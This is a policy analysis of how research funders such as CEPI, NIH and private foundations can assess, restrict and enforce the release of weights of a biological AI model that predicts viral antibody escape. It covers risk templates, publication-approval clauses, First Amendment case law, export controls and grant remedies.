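The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), an international vaccine funder based in Oslo, asks more about these matters than most funders do before it pays for an AI tool. *Strengthening biosecurity and biosafety oversight*, by Shallcross and Hebbeler, lists the nine requirements for grantees and partners in CEPI's first Biosecurity Policy, published in 2026. Most concern laboratory work, but at least three apply to a model: grantees must assess biosecurity risks, protect sensitive information and develop emerging technologies responsibly.

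CEPI's (2026) self-assessment form for grantees partly defines the last of these. Grantees must complete a separate AI form if they use or develop AI tools "to predict or modify viral sequences." The antibody model predicts how changes to a viral protein affect binding, so a laboratory that wanted to avoid the extra form could claim that the model predicts binding, not sequences.

CEPI's AI form, *AI tool risk identification* (template dated February 2, 2026), has a much broader scope. It is for projects that develop AI tools, including language models, AI agents and any tool trained on biological data to provide designs, insights or predictions about biology. The antibody model clearly fits the last category.

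The applicant works through the template in this order:

1. Describe the tool, its developer and its intended uses, and say whether the project includes laboratory work or is likely to generate a virus with greater epidemic potential.
2. Score how far the tool could help an expert cause harm, how far it could help a non-expert, and how autonomously it operates. Each score runs from 1 to 4, with a justification and a description of the safeguards.
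3. Score the balance of benefits and risks from 1 to 5. Say whether the tool will be fully open source and, if so, justify that choice.
4. Describe the safety measures, such as limits on access, filtering of the training data, guardrails and testing by insiders or outsiders. Say whether the proposal includes work and money for safety tests.
5. Score the residual risk, meaning the risk left after the safeguards, in five areas on a scale from 1 to 5. Then give an overall rating.
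6. Sign a statement that the answers are accurate and that the team will tell CEPI if the assessed risk changes.

In its open-source question, CEPI requires applicants to explain why they should publish everything, but it doesn't say what would count as a good reason. In most of biology, a laboratory instead has to explain why it is not sharing something.

CEPI's biosecurity and scientific teams then review the form, and can record any of five outcomes:

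| Outcome | What follows |
|---|---|
| Insufficient information | The applicant has to supply more |
| Rejected | CEPI does not accept the tool, the activity or the proposed safeguards |
| Further evaluation | The project goes to CEPI's governance process because of its level of risk |
| Agreed in principle | The project can proceed with extra oversight and risk tracking, "required prior to funding" |
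| Accepted | The project can proceed with the safeguards already in place |

Agreement in principle comes closest to a conditional award, although its condition must be met before funding starts. CEPI can withhold its money until the extra oversight is in place, but that oversight would have to include a rule about release to hold back a model that the laboratory finishes three years later.

CEPI has left itself room to require a release plan. In its template, it warns applicants that it "may require" outside experts to evaluate tools with high or uncertain risk, and that it may require managed access where necessary. It may also pay for the work needed to reduce a risk. This wording gives applicants fair notice and lets CEPI tailor its requirements to each project. But the template alone does not oblige a grantee to provide an evaluation, so the award agreement has to make any such requirement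 binding.

### The form applied to the antibody model

An honest applicant might complete the scored questions for the antibody model as follows:

| Question | Answer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Could an expert cause harm more easily with it? | Yes, if it works on unfamiliar viruses | 3 out of 4 |
| Could it help a non-expert? | A little, since using a ranking still takes laboratory skill | 2 out of 4 |
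| How autonomous is it? | It only scores changes that a person enters | 1 out of 4 |
| How do benefits compare with risks? | Benefits moderately outweigh risks | 2 out of 5 |

The laboratory would answer yes to the open-source question and might justify this by saying that other groups need the weights to check its results. Under safety measures, it could cite the outside evaluation in month 33 and the $100,000 set aside for it.

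The residual scores depend on which release the laboratory has in mind. The table compares open weights with managed access, again using invented scores:

| Risk area | Open weights | Managed access |
|---|---|---|
| Involves laboratory work | 1 | 1 |
| Increases likelihood of harm | 3 | 2 |
| Lowers barrier to harm | 2 | 1 |
| Autonomy | 1 | 1 |
| Benefit compared with risk | 2 | 2 |
| Average | 1.8 | 1.4 |
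| Highest score | 3 | 2 |

CEPI provides a box for the overall rating but no method for reaching it. For open weights, averaging the scores gives 1.8 out of 5, which suggests little risk, while taking the highest score gives 3, the middle of the scale. The average is lower partly because the project does no laboratory work, although someone who misused the published weights would do that work elsewhere.

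The change of scale adds to the confusion. A tool that causes a "significant increase in likelihood of harm" scores 4, the maximum, in the first part of the template. If the applicant copies that 4 into the residual table, it becomes the second-highest score there.

No rule links the overall rating to any of the five outcomes either. There is a case for leaving the decision to the two CEPI teams, because a formula would make scores that are mostly guesses look more precise than they are, and the teams can read the justifications as well as the numbers. But applicants cannot predict what CEPI will ask of them, and it could treat two similar projects differently. A simple minimum rule would help without replacing judgment. For example, a funder could require an outside evaluation before release for any project that scores 3 or more for likelihood of harm.

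A more serious problem is that the applicant supplies these scores before the model exists. The score of 3 for expert misuse applies only if the model works on unfamiliar viruses, which nobody will know until around month 30. CEPI says it can use the template both before and after an award, and it expects regular updates to each project's risk register. But the template sets no date for scoring the finished model. The funder of the antibody grant could fix this by requiring the laboratory to complete the form again once the model is finished, with the testers' results attached.

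Even a carefully completed form would not be a release plan, because it has no space for a release date, a list of eligible users, custody after the grant or the consequences of a bad test result. Its examples of access levels are fully open-source code, an open interface and a restricted interface, so an applicant who wants to give the weights to a few vetted laboratories would have to explain that separately.

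### How far funders have put this into practice

CEPI's public documents show that it is still phasing in the policy. Shallcross and Hebbeler wrote that CEPI would begin with new awardees while working with existing partners, then add the policy to its code for third parties in mid-2026. CEPI's biosecurity forms page lists the AI template as "in development," but the page is undated and may be older than the template.

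Two calls for proposals from spring 2026 are consistent with a gradual rollout. CEPI's *Innovations to Prepare for Future Epidemics and Pandemics* (2026), issued in April, offers up to $1 million for early work that can include designing immunogens, the parts of a vaccine that provoke an immune response. It lets CEPI end an award under agreed go/no-go criteria, but its list of research policies omits the Biosecurity Policy. CEPI's *Call for Proposals* (2026), which opened on May 29 for vaccines against the Bundibugyo species of Ebola virus, lists the policy and its nine requirements, but the call's award conditions do not mention the AI template.

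Both calls fund vaccine candidates, not AI models, so their omission of the AI template isn't very significant. An applicant with an AI tool might receive the form later, during contract negotiations. But there appear to be no public examples of a completed form, or of a signed award that uses one to restrict a model's release. CEPI is therefore a good precedent for asking applicants these questions, but so far a weak one for holding grantees to their answers.

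CEPI does plan to manage access to its own AI platform, the Pandemic Preparedness Engine. In *Biosecurity-by-Design for CEPI’s Pandemic Preparedness Engine*, Carter and Olsen describe a system in which AI agents will help with tasks from outbreak surveillance to vaccine design, and users will face stricter checks to use riskier tools. They acknowledge that there are no established best practices for biological AI tools and that technical development is only beginning. The plan resembles the NTI framework but does not independently support it, because Sarah Carter is an author of both documents and a biosecurity consultant at CEPI.

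Such a platform could solve the custody problem for small grantees. The antibody laboratory could hand its model to the funder's platform in month 36, where permanent staff would vet users and monitor queries. The laboratory would have to trust the funder to keep the model available.

CEPI also helped start the Bio Funders Compact, a public pledge by organizations that pay for biological research. NTI's *International Bio Funders Compact to Integrate Biosecurity into Life Science Research Funding* (2024) lists Sentinel Bio and the Global Health Security Fund among the founding signatories. Signatories promise to review biosecurity before funding a project and to assess afterwards whether researchers followed good practice. They also promise to write an implementation plan, put someone in charge and share what they learn.

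The pledge to check researchers' conduct after funding is a step toward re-review, but a laboratory could follow every good practice and still produce a model too dangerous to publish. None of the five commitments mentions AI models or their release.

Signatories have at least discussed the subject. NTI's *Biological Research Funders Prioritize Stronger Biosecurity and Biosafety Practices* (2025) reports that funders discussed AI design tools at a May 2025 meeting and stressed both equitable access and responsible use. NTI guidance also tells funders to put compliance requirements into their funding agreements, and a release plan must be in the agreement to be binding. Such requirements are needed because private funders often have few or no biosecurity safeguards, according to NTI's *International Bio Funders Compact*.

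### What became of promises to share data

Funders have much more experience with plans for sharing data. NIH's data management and sharing policy took effect in January 2023 and applies to research that generates scientific data. Applicants submit a plan covering what data they will produce, where they will keep them, when others can have them and what limits will apply. Once NIH approves the plan, following it becomes a term of the award. Researchers generally have to share the data when they publish their findings or when the award ends, whichever comes first.

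A release plan has the same legal structure, in which the grantee writes the document and the funder makes it binding. The record of similar promises is poor. In *Many researchers were not compliant with their published data sharing statement*, Gabelica, Bojčić and Puljak (2022) requested the data behind 1,792 biomedical papers whose researchers had stated that they were willing to share it. They received data for only 123 papers, or about 7 percent, and most requests went unanswered.

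Those authors had made their promises to journals. In *A funder-imposed data publication requirement seldom inspired data sharing* (2018), Couture and colleagues tested whether a promise to a funder carries more weight. They sought data from 315 projects funded by the council that supported research after the Exxon Valdez oil spill, which required grantees to make their data public, and recovered data from 26 percent. In half of the failures, they had lost contact with the researcher, and in about a third, the researcher was unwilling to share.

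Both studies concern people who failed to share, whereas the danger with a biological model is that someone shares too much. Neglect therefore threatens safety less than these figures suggest, because a laboratory that does nothing leaves its weights on its own server. Neglect does much more damage to the parts of a release plan that need continuing work. Vaccine designers lose the benefit that justified the grant if nobody answers their requests for access, and the safeguards don't work if nobody reads the query logs.

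The lost contacts show that custody is a particular risk. A plan that names only the lead researcher may fail when that person moves or retires, so it should also bind the university and name an office. The funder can also choose commitments it can check from outside. It can confirm in a few minutes that an API is working, or send a test request and see whether anyone replies within ten days. The funder should do both at least once a year while the plan lasts.

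### When other rules demand openness

A laboratory can easily write a data plan that conflicts with the release plan in the same application. If NIH funded the antibody model, the data plan might commit the laboratory to posting its binding measurements while the release plan kept the weights private. Anyone with the measurements and the code could then train a copy. NIH accepts ethical, legal and technical reasons for limiting access to data, so the laboratory could request controlled access to the riskiest measurements, but it would have to do so when writing the data plan.

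Journals' openness rules are a further obstacle, and Carter and Butchello report that many funders have similar rules. Several of their interviewees had negotiated with publishers over what to release. One group at a US national laboratory built a detailed epidemic model for government use only and found that very few journals would publish results from a model that readers could not obtain.

Editors do make exceptions. *Science* published a study of how AI-designed sequences could get past the checks of companies that sell synthetic DNA. Microsoft, whose researchers worked on the study, worked with IBBIS, a biosecurity nonprofit, to arrange tiered access to the riskier data and tools. Editors may also need less than their journal's policy implies. Carter and Butchello suggest that the code alone may be enough to judge a new modelling method, although checking the accuracy of its predictions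 would require running the trained model.

Funders can consistently ask for both openness and restriction if they specify what each applies to. In its two spring calls, CEPI asks for open-access publication of results, which lets anyone read the paper but does not by itself oblige researchers to post a model. In a June call for evidence on the Bundibugyo outbreak, CEPI (2026) listed creating open-source analytical infrastructure as possible work. Software that estimates disease burden does not carry the same risk as a model that ranks ways for a virus to escape antibodies.

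For the antibody grant, a short clause could settle which promise prevails:

> 1. If this release plan conflicts with another sharing requirement in the award, the release plan governs the weights, the training code and any unpublished binding measurements.
> 2. The Funder must not treat withholding under this plan as a breach of its open-data rules.
> 3. After the Panel's decision, the Laboratory may let a journal's reviewers query the model, unless the Panel has forbidden all sharing.
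> 4. The Laboratory must tell the journal about these limits when it submits a paper.

The second paragraph protects the laboratory from a penalty for being careful. It applies only to rules the funder can waive, which do not include a journal's rules. Before it signs, while it can still negotiate the plan, the laboratory should ask the journals it hopes to publish in whether they would accept restricted access.

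## Funder approval before model weights are published

Publication approval requires the grantee to get the funder's written consent before publishing something, in this case a model's weights. Unlike a release plan, it lets the funder stop a release because of a danger that neither side foresaw. It is also the award term most likely to raise problems under US law, at least when the funder is a federal agency.

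Some milder terms give the funder a warning but no veto:

| Term | What the laboratory must do before publishing | If the funder objects |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Tell the funder | The laboratory can publish anyway |
| Consultation | Ask for comments and consider them | The laboratory can publish once it has considered them |
| Fixed delay | Wait for a set period, such as 30 days | The laboratory can publish when the period ends |
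| Publication approval | Obtain written consent | The laboratory cannot publish |

The draft hazard clause for the antibody grant already requires the laboratory to get the panel's consent before it shares the weights. A general veto would be broader, because the funder could refuse even after the panel had approved.

### A paper without the weights

An approval term has to state whether it covers the paper, the weights or both. The National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025) cites Anthony Gitter of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, who warned that developers can release weights, code and data at any time on virtually any platform. Some skip journals altogether. A term that covers only "publications" might therefore not apply to weights posted on the laboratory's website.

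For the antibody grant, the funder can control the release of the weights without restricting the paper. Readers could learn how the laboratory built the model and how well it performed, but they could not use the paper to rank new changes unless it printed the model's predictions in bulk. A surface protein of 1,200 amino acids has 22,800 possible single changes, few enough for a spreadsheet, and a complete table would reveal much of what the model can predict about that protein. The grant term should cover such tables as well.

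A paper without weights can still count as open publication if it presents a new method, but this is less clear if its main claim is a level of accuracy that outsiders cannot check. The laboratory would also lose some professional credit. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), written by a University of Virginia academic who sits on promotion committees, reports that these committees took years to recognize open-source software and mostly would not value a managed-access release in the same way.

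### Directive 189 and the defense clause

The White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), or National Security Decision Directive 189, sets out how agencies should control research they fund at universities and laboratories. The US government feared at the time that Soviet bloc countries were collecting American research for military use, although a National Academy of Sciences study had found that universities were a minor source of what they obtained. The directive defines fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly. If national security requires control, the agency must classify the work. Otherwise it may not restrict how researchers conduct or report it, "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes."

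A federal agency would therefore seem to need statutory authority to require its approval before a university publishes the weights of an unclassified model. The agency could argue that publishing a paper counts as reporting the research, even if the weights stay private. But the directive is also meant to keep the "products" of fundamental research unrestricted, and weights are plainly a product.

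The directive instructs federal agencies, so it does not bind a private foundation, and a president could revoke it. The Department of War (2026), formerly the Department of Defense, still uses the directive's definition of fundamental research in its guidance on reviewing proposals.

In a 2008 memo, *Contracted Fundamental Research*, the Department of Defense's under secretary in charge of acquisition also told the military services and defense agencies not to restrict disclosure of fundamental research unless the work is classified or a statute, regulation or executive order requires the restriction. The memo allows rare exceptions for some applied research on campus, but senior officials must review each one. Any restriction on publication must appear in the award and match what the agency announced when it invited proposals, so a program manager who becomes worried about a finished model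 could not simply add one.

The default is the opposite in defense contracts, where *Disclosure of Information* (2016), a standard clause in the Defense Department's contracting rules (DFARS), forbids contractors to release any unclassified information about the contract without the contracting officer's written approval. The clause covers every medium, so it presumably applies to model weights. Contractors must request approval at least ten business days before the planned release, but the officer has no deadline to respond, and the contractor cannot release the information until the officer approves.

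The Department of Defense (2013) amended this clause to exempt a project if the contracting officer determines in writing that the work is fundamental research and involves no protected defense information. A university should get that determination before it starts work, even as a subcontractor, because the main contractor must include a similar restriction in all its subcontracts.

### Stanford v. Sullivan

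The closest court ruling on this kind of term is the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Board of Tr. of Leland Stanford Un. v. Sullivan* (1991). In 1989 an institute within NIH announced a five-year study of an artificial heart device, with about $1.5 million for each of two research centers. Researchers had to give 45 days' notice before publishing preliminary findings. If the contracting officer objected, the researchers could file a claim, and the officer had another 60 days to decide it. After that, their only recourse was to sue.

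Stanford refused the clause. The institute withdrew its offer on August 31, 1990, and gave the contract to St. Louis University six days later, according to the Stanford University News Service's *U.S. District Court Rules Against Censorship of Research Data*. Stanford sued that October. In September 1991 Judge Harold Greene ordered the government to give Stanford the contract without the clause.

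Greene treated the clause as a prior restraint, a rule that lets officials suppress speech before anyone hears it. American courts allow prior restraints only in exceptional cases. He held that the First Amendment protects scientific expression just as it does political expression. The government conceded that it could not impose this restraint on scientists it did not fund, so he had to decide whether funding the research allowed it to do so.

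Earlier that year, in *Rust v. Sullivan*, the Supreme Court had let the government bar staff at federally funded family planning clinics from discussing abortion with patients. Greene found two reasons to decide differently:

- The clinic staff could discuss abortion outside the funded project, whereas the Stanford researchers could not discuss their findings at any time or on anyone else's money.
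- The Supreme Court had singled out universities as places where vague or overbroad conditions on funding are unconstitutional. The institute's clause covered findings that "could" lead to mistaken conclusions that "might" threaten public health, and findings that might have adverse effects on the agency itself. Greene thought no careful researcher could tell what was safe to publish.

A narrow term on weights would avoid some of these faults:

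| Issue in the case | The 1989 clause | Draft clause for the antibody grant |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Preliminary findings, including public discussion of them | Weights of models trained under the award |
| Standard | A possible threat to health, or harm to the agency | A score of 0.6 or higher on unfamiliar viruses |
| Decision-maker | A contracting officer who apparently was not a scientist | Three experts named in the award |

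Greene's first argument would also be weaker against such a term. He reasoned that nobody could separate what the lead researcher learned on the project from what he already knew after almost 20 years of work on the device. A file of weights is easy to separate from what its creators know, and they could still talk about everything else. The safety argument would be stronger, too, because anyone could download open weights, whereas only 20 of the heart devices would have been available, under strict control.

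Even so, a court might not uphold the term. Greene held that even a temporary restraint violates the First Amendment, so a short review period would not ensure that the term is lawful. But Greene was a trial judge, and other courts don't have to follow his decision. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that groups receiving US money to fight HIV had to adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The Court distinguished conditions that define a funded program from conditions that use the money to control speech outside the program. That distinction broadly supports Greene's approach, but an agency could argue that keeping a program's own model private is part of defining the program.

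The First Amendment does not limit private foundations, so if a foundation paid for the antibody model, its power to veto publication would depend on the contract.

### Export controls and foreign students

Export rules apply no matter who pays for the research. Under US law, showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country can count as an export to that person's home country. Universities seldom have to think about this for ordinary research, because the Commerce Department's rules exclude technology and software that result from fundamental research, provided the researchers intend to publish them and are free to do so. In 2001 COGR, an association of research universities, said this freedom included open participation as well as open publication.

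A laboratory that agrees to seek a funder's approval before publishing its model weights is no longer free to publish them, so the weights lose the fundamental research exclusion from export controls until the restriction ends. The Commerce Department's rules allow a sponsor to briefly review work for patentable inventions or its own confidential information, but they do not list a review for biological hazard. Stanford University's guidance page for researchers, *Fundamental Research* (2021), attributes the exclusion and its limits to National Security Decision Directive 189. However, the directive does not mention export controls, and the conditions that apply are in the regulations.

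If the exclusion is lost, a foreign student may need a licence, depending on the student's nationality and whether the weights fall into a controlled category. The Commerce Department controls some technology for developing or producing listed pathogens, but it is unclear whether an antibody model would be covered. The university would need an answer before the student opened the weights file, which could be in the first year, since the restriction applies from the day the award begins. If the answer were slow or unfavorable, the easiest course would be to take the student off the project.

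This could affect many people. In 2000, Stanford News reported that foreign students made up 30 percent of Stanford's graduate students, in an article about stricter export rules for defense-related technology. Universities also have a new reason for caution, because in 2026 the Department of War ordered some of them to audit their foreign collaborations and check the exposure of export-controlled research by August 31.

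The funder can limit the damage by letting researchers publish the paper and the code without approval, because the exclusion applies separately to each piece of technology or software that they intend to publish. Asking the university to withhold the weights voluntarily does not avoid the problem, because results that a university chooses to restrict also come under the export rules. Requiring the laboratory only to notify the funder carries much less risk, since the laboratory remains free to publish.

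### What weights are and who owns them

Courts have not settled whether the First Amendment protects model weights. The closest cases concern computer code. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the Constitution protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court agreed that code is speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did.

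Weights fit the second case better, because hardly anyone can get an idea from reading millions of numbers, and people want the file mainly to run it. But scientists also study weights and share them as research results, so a judge could reasonably see a ban on publishing them as a limit on scientific communication.

Under the federal grant rules, the university holds title to intangible property it acquires under an award. The government keeps a right to use and publish the data, and any copyrighted work, for its own purposes. The rules give it no general power to stop the university from publishing the results, so that power has to come from a term in the award.

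It is also unclear whether weights can be copyrighted, because US copyright requires a human author and software produces the final numbers. A funder should therefore name the weights in the agreement rather than rely on words such as "data," "software" or "work product."

### Controls that begin with the data

NIH has already restricted the release of weights for models trained on human genetic data that researchers need permission to obtain. NIH's *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (2025) classifies these models, including their parameters, as "Data Derivatives." Researchers may share them only with collaborators who also have permission to use the data, and may not keep them when the project closes, though they can ask to renew a project that is about to expire.

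The restriction is meant to protect privacy. NIH's *Request for Information on Responsibly Developing and Sharing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025) calls it a temporary pause and explains that a model might memorize and leak its training data, but does not mention biological weapons.

NIH has since updated a related set of duties for people who build software and infrastructure around its restricted data. Its *Update to Standard Language for Developer Terms of Access* (2026) puts these duties into the terms of awards. Developers may not pass on derivatives of the data without NIH's approval and must destroy them at the end. If they break the terms, NIH can ask a court for an injunction. So NIH is willing to use an award to control something made from data, but a grant alone does not trigger the duty, which still begins when a researcher gets access to a restricted dataset.

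The antibody model would probably fall outside all of this, because binding measurements for viral proteins are not human genetic data. This gap may become explicit, since NIH (2025) proposed in December to limit its genomic data policy to human data. Comments closed on March 18, 2026, and NIH does not appear to have issued a final version.

A biosecurity proposal would cover the antibody data directly. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) sorts newly created data into five Biosecurity Data Levels. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026) presented the idea in *Science* the same month.

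| Level | Data that could teach a model about | Access control |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not listed below, which is the vast majority of biology | None required |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access |
| 2 | Traits such as host range, in viral families that could cause animal pandemics | Checks on the user's identity |
| 3 | Traits such as immune evasion, in viral families likely to infect people | Approval of the intended use |
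| 4 | Enhanced versions of such traits, in viral families likely to cause human pandemics | Pre-screening |

The examples for level 4 include antibody binding measurements for viral families with pandemic potential, so the hypothetical laboratory's data could well belong there. At levels 3 and 4, researchers would bring their code to a secure computing environment and work on the data there. The environment should block the export of raw weights trained on high-hazard data. This is stricter than a funder's veto because the laboratory would never have a copy of the weights to publish.

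Bloomfield and colleagues want an independent government board to write the rules and directly review some of the more concerning types of experiment, so Level 4 data would probably face government review before release. They also want guaranteed deadlines and appeals, and rules that bind all scientists, including those without public funding.

Bloomfield and colleagues support controlling data with evidence that models do worse on viruses when developers leave viral sequences out of the training set. When researchers trained Evo 2 further on viruses that infect people, it became better at predicting which variants of the COVID-19 virus would escape immunity. But Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that several models predict viral fitness from sequences alone, without the laboratory measurements that the upper levels of their data controls are meant to protect. If that approach keeps improving,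 the levels will need revision.

### The argument for a veto

A funder that wants the power to refuse publication, beyond any agreed test, has to accept five claims:

1. Some models it pays for could help someone cause serious harm if their weights were public.
2. Nobody can recall published weights.
3. The laboratory may publish a dangerous model anyway.
4. The funder, or someone it appoints, can recognize the danger.
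5. Keeping this model private makes a real difference.

The second claim is the least likely to be wrong. The first is plausible for the antibody model but not for most biological models. The third can be true without bad faith, because a laboratory that has promised open weights, and whose members need open releases for promotion, will tend to read ambiguous evidence in favor of publishing.

The fourth is more open to doubt. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, which makes synthetic DNA, told the National Academies workshop how reviewers had judged a sensitive report on gaps in DNA screening. Their opinions ranged widely and followed their personal tolerance for risk. The most cautious reviewers tended to have the most influence, because information was removed from the report until everyone was satisfied. Nick Sofroniew of EvolutionaryScale, an AI company, had a better experience when his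 company asked outside experts to concentrate on concrete, immediate risks, and they agreed fairly easily. A funder's reviewers are likely to do better with a specific question than with a general request to identify risks.

The fifth claim fails if a similar model is already public or soon will be. A veto is therefore most useful when the laboratory has data that nobody else has.

A funder that accepts all five claims still has to weigh the veto's drawbacks. The most serious is censorship, and the 1989 heart clause is a good reason to worry about it. Officials who had a power meant to protect public health also let themselves block findings that were bad for the agency. A veto should therefore cover only weights and bulk predictions, and the award should bar the funder from using it because of embarrassment, politics or disagreement with the science.

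A more ordinary problem is that approval takes time. Bloomfield and colleagues report that NIH committees can take months to consider requests for genetic data, and the heart clause allowed 105 days for the officer's two decisions alone. Delay matters most in an outbreak, when vaccine designers would want the antibody model at once. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) raises the same problem for data controls. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions on data about any pathogen causing a significant outbreak. Published weights would remain public after the outbreak ended, so giving vetted users faster access is a safer exception for them.

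Officials may also lack the expertise to judge. Greene asked how a contracting officer with no scientific training could decide whether a conclusion was wrong. Using expert reviewers would address that objection, but not the objection that a funder has its own interests. Bloomfield and colleagues want a neutral arbiter that is not made up of scientists' "patrons," which is a reason not to give the funder the final decision.

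Withholding a model's weights makes the research harder to reproduce, and a deadline for the funder's approval would not prevent this. Journal reviewers and vetted users could query the model and check its predictions, but they could not examine its internals to find out why it makes them.

A term with these limits might look like this for the antibody grant, in place of a general veto:

> This clause covers the weights and any bulk table of the model's predictions. The Laboratory may publish its papers and methods without approval. After the Panel approves open release, the Funder has 30 days to object in writing. If it does not object, the Laboratory may publish. The Funder may object only by identifying evidence that the Panel did not consider and that shows a specific way to cause serious harm with the model. The Panel must then decide within 30 days whether the objection justifies keeping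 the weights private.

Silence counts as consent here because the panel has already examined the test results, but it should not count before the panel's first decision, when nobody independent has judged the model. If the panel is late at either stage, the weights should stay private at the funder's expense. The panel's first review, the funder's objection and the panel's answer could take 90 days in all, which would just fit between the end of testing in month 33 and the end of the award.

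A private foundation could use this clause after checking the export rules. A federal agency would have a harder time, because Directive 189 makes no exception for approval terms that are narrow or quick. Even the panel's original power to refuse release might conflict with the directive. An agency that wants either term should find a statute that supports it before inviting proposals. Without one, the agency could require testing and notice before release, which would warn it of a dangerous model but leave the release decision to the laboratory.

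## Enforcing conditions after the money is spent

The panel for the antibody grant can forbid the laboratory to publish its model's weights, but it decides this around month 34 of a 36-month award. Funders usually enforce conditions by threatening to stop payment, and by then the funder has paid out nearly all the money. It then has to rely on money it held back and on penalties that extend beyond the award.

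### What is still unpaid when the panel decides

The table compares steady payments of $1 million a year with a schedule in which the funder holds back 10 percent of each payment until month 48, a year after the project ends.

| Month | Event | Unpaid with steady payments | Unpaid with 10 percent held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | Testers try out the smaller model | $1,500,000 | $1,650,000 |
| 30 | The laboratory finishes training | $500,000 | $750,000 |
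| 33 | Testers finish | $250,000 | $525,000 |
| 34 | The panel decides | $167,000 | $450,000 |
| 36 | The award ends | $0 | $300,000 |
| 48 | The funder makes the final payment | $0 | $0 |

With steady payments, the funder has about $167,000 left to withhold when the panel decides, and that money pays the people who would set up managed access. The $300,000 held back is more useful because it is still unpaid when the work ends. The funder should release it if the laboratory has kept its promises about the weights, regardless of how the model scored.

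Holding back a payment has drawbacks. The university has to cover $300,000 of salaries and computing for up to four years, which a small institution may be unable to do. If the funder keeps the money, the university bears the loss, while the researcher who posted the weights may lose nothing personally and gain a well-known model. The threat of losing the money also ends in month 48, although the release plan requires the university to look after the weights for five years. Paying $60,000 a year over those five years would keep some money at stake throughout, but the amount would shrink each year.

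A private foundation can write such a schedule into its agreement. A federal agency would find this harder to do with an ordinary grant, because grant rules generally require it to pay allowable costs and let it withhold payment only for particular reasons, such as noncompliance.

### Remedies under the federal grant rules

The government-wide grant rules, 2 CFR 200, give an agency several remedies. All were designed mainly to protect public money.

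| Remedy | What the agency can do | Weakness for a finished model |
|---|---|---|
| Specific conditions | Require extra reports or approvals, or reimburse costs instead of paying in advance | Little work remains to approve |
| Withholding payment | Hold money until the laboratory complies | Little money remains |
| Disallowing costs | Refuse to pay for activity connected with the violation | Posting a file costs almost nothing |
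| Suspension | Pause the award | The laboratory still has the weights |
| Termination | End the award early | The laboratory still has the weights and loses a reason to cooperate |
| Closeout | Collect final reports and settle the accounts | Most of the agency's remaining rights concern money, property and records |

Disallowing costs looks the most promising, since it can apply to money the agency has already paid. If the laboratory posted its weights in breach of the award, the agency might argue that the whole training run was connected with the violation and demand the money back. The university would answer that it trained the model as agreed and broke the rules only by posting the weights. An award that states in advance which costs the university must repay would avoid that argument, if the agency has the authority to include such a term.

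The recipient normally has 120 days after the award ends to submit its final reports. The agency can still recover improper costs after closeout, but it generally has to decide to do so while the recipient must still keep its records, usually for three years from the final financial report. The agency therefore probably can't use this remedy against a laboratory that posts its model weights in the fifth year after the award ends.

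Other transactions give the funder slightly more flexibility. In a payment schedule like DARPA's, the funder could add late milestones, such as reports in months 42 and 48 on who holds the weights. But each payment would have to reflect the cost of the work, and a short report about a secure server might justify a payment of $10,000 rather than $300,000.

A foundation has to rely on its contract. If it learns that the laboratory is about to publish, it can ask a court for an injunction forbidding the release. Once the file is public, the foundation can sue for damages, but it will struggle to prove that it lost any money. The parties can agree on a sum in advance, but American courts refuse to enforce one that is a punishment rather than a reasonable estimate of the harm, and the harm from a published biological model would be hard to estimate.

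### Penalties that reach the university's other grants

The largest federal penalties can affect an institution's other funding, however much of one award remains unpaid. Under the U.S. government policy of July 2026, an institution that violates its oversight, tracking or reporting duties can lose ongoing federal funding immediately and become ineligible for federal life sciences money for up to five years. Agencies may treat a researcher's violation as the institution's. A university with hundreds of federal grants could therefore lose far more than the final $167,000 of one grant.

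The policy also makes compliance "material" to the government's decision to pay. This wording refers to the False Claims Act, under which the government can recover three times its loss, plus penalties, from anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for payment. Whistleblowers can bring these cases themselves and keep part of the proceeds. But the Supreme Court held in *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016) that the government cannot make a requirement material just by calling it material.

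Agencies are due to include these terms in every life sciences award, including other transactions. The policy's definition of life sciences research covers bioinformatics, so the terms would probably appear in a federal version of the antibody grant. But the terms enforce the policy's own rules, which largely exempt computational work. The laboratory could face these penalties if it hid a foreign partner that was on the government's list of entities of concern, or used its model to make a more dangerous virus. If it posted weights that the panel had told it to keep private, it would violate the award's conditions but not necessarily the policy.

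An agency could try to close this gap by also making compliance with the hazard clause material to payment. National Law Review's *Federal Certification and Contracting Requirements for Colleges and Universities* describes recent federal terms that enforce rules on discrimination in the same way.

Even then, the timing would matter, because the False Claims Act punishes false claims for payment, not broken promises in general. Suppose the laboratory truthfully certifies in month 36 that nobody outside the project has the weights, collects its last payment, and posts the weights in month 40. It has broken its promise, but its claim was true when made. A payment in month 48 would require another certification, which gives the funder a second reason to hold some money back.

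It is still uncertain how the new penalties will work. *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research and Restricts Certain International Projects* (Baer, 2026) lists their effect on existing awards and the precise reach of the false-claims language among the open questions. Very large penalties can also be hard to use. An official may hesitate to cut off a medical school's federal funding over a file that one laboratory uploaded, and the laboratory may expect that hesitation.

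### The proposed rewrite of the grant rules

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) wants to give agencies broader powers during an award. OMB's *Regulation for Federal Financial Assistance* (2026), the proposal published on May 29, would change several of the remedies that matter here:

| Subject | Proposed change | Effect on the antibody grant |
|---|---|---|
| Termination | An agency could end most discretionary awards whenever it decided that doing so was in its interest | The agency could stop a worrying project without proving a violation |
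| Other grounds for termination | An agency could still add its own, if the law permits | A failed hazard evaluation could be one of them |
| Suspension | An agency could issue a written order to stop work | The agency could pause training while it sought advice |
| Payment requests | Most recipients would have to explain what each payment was for | Staff might notice an unplanned training run |
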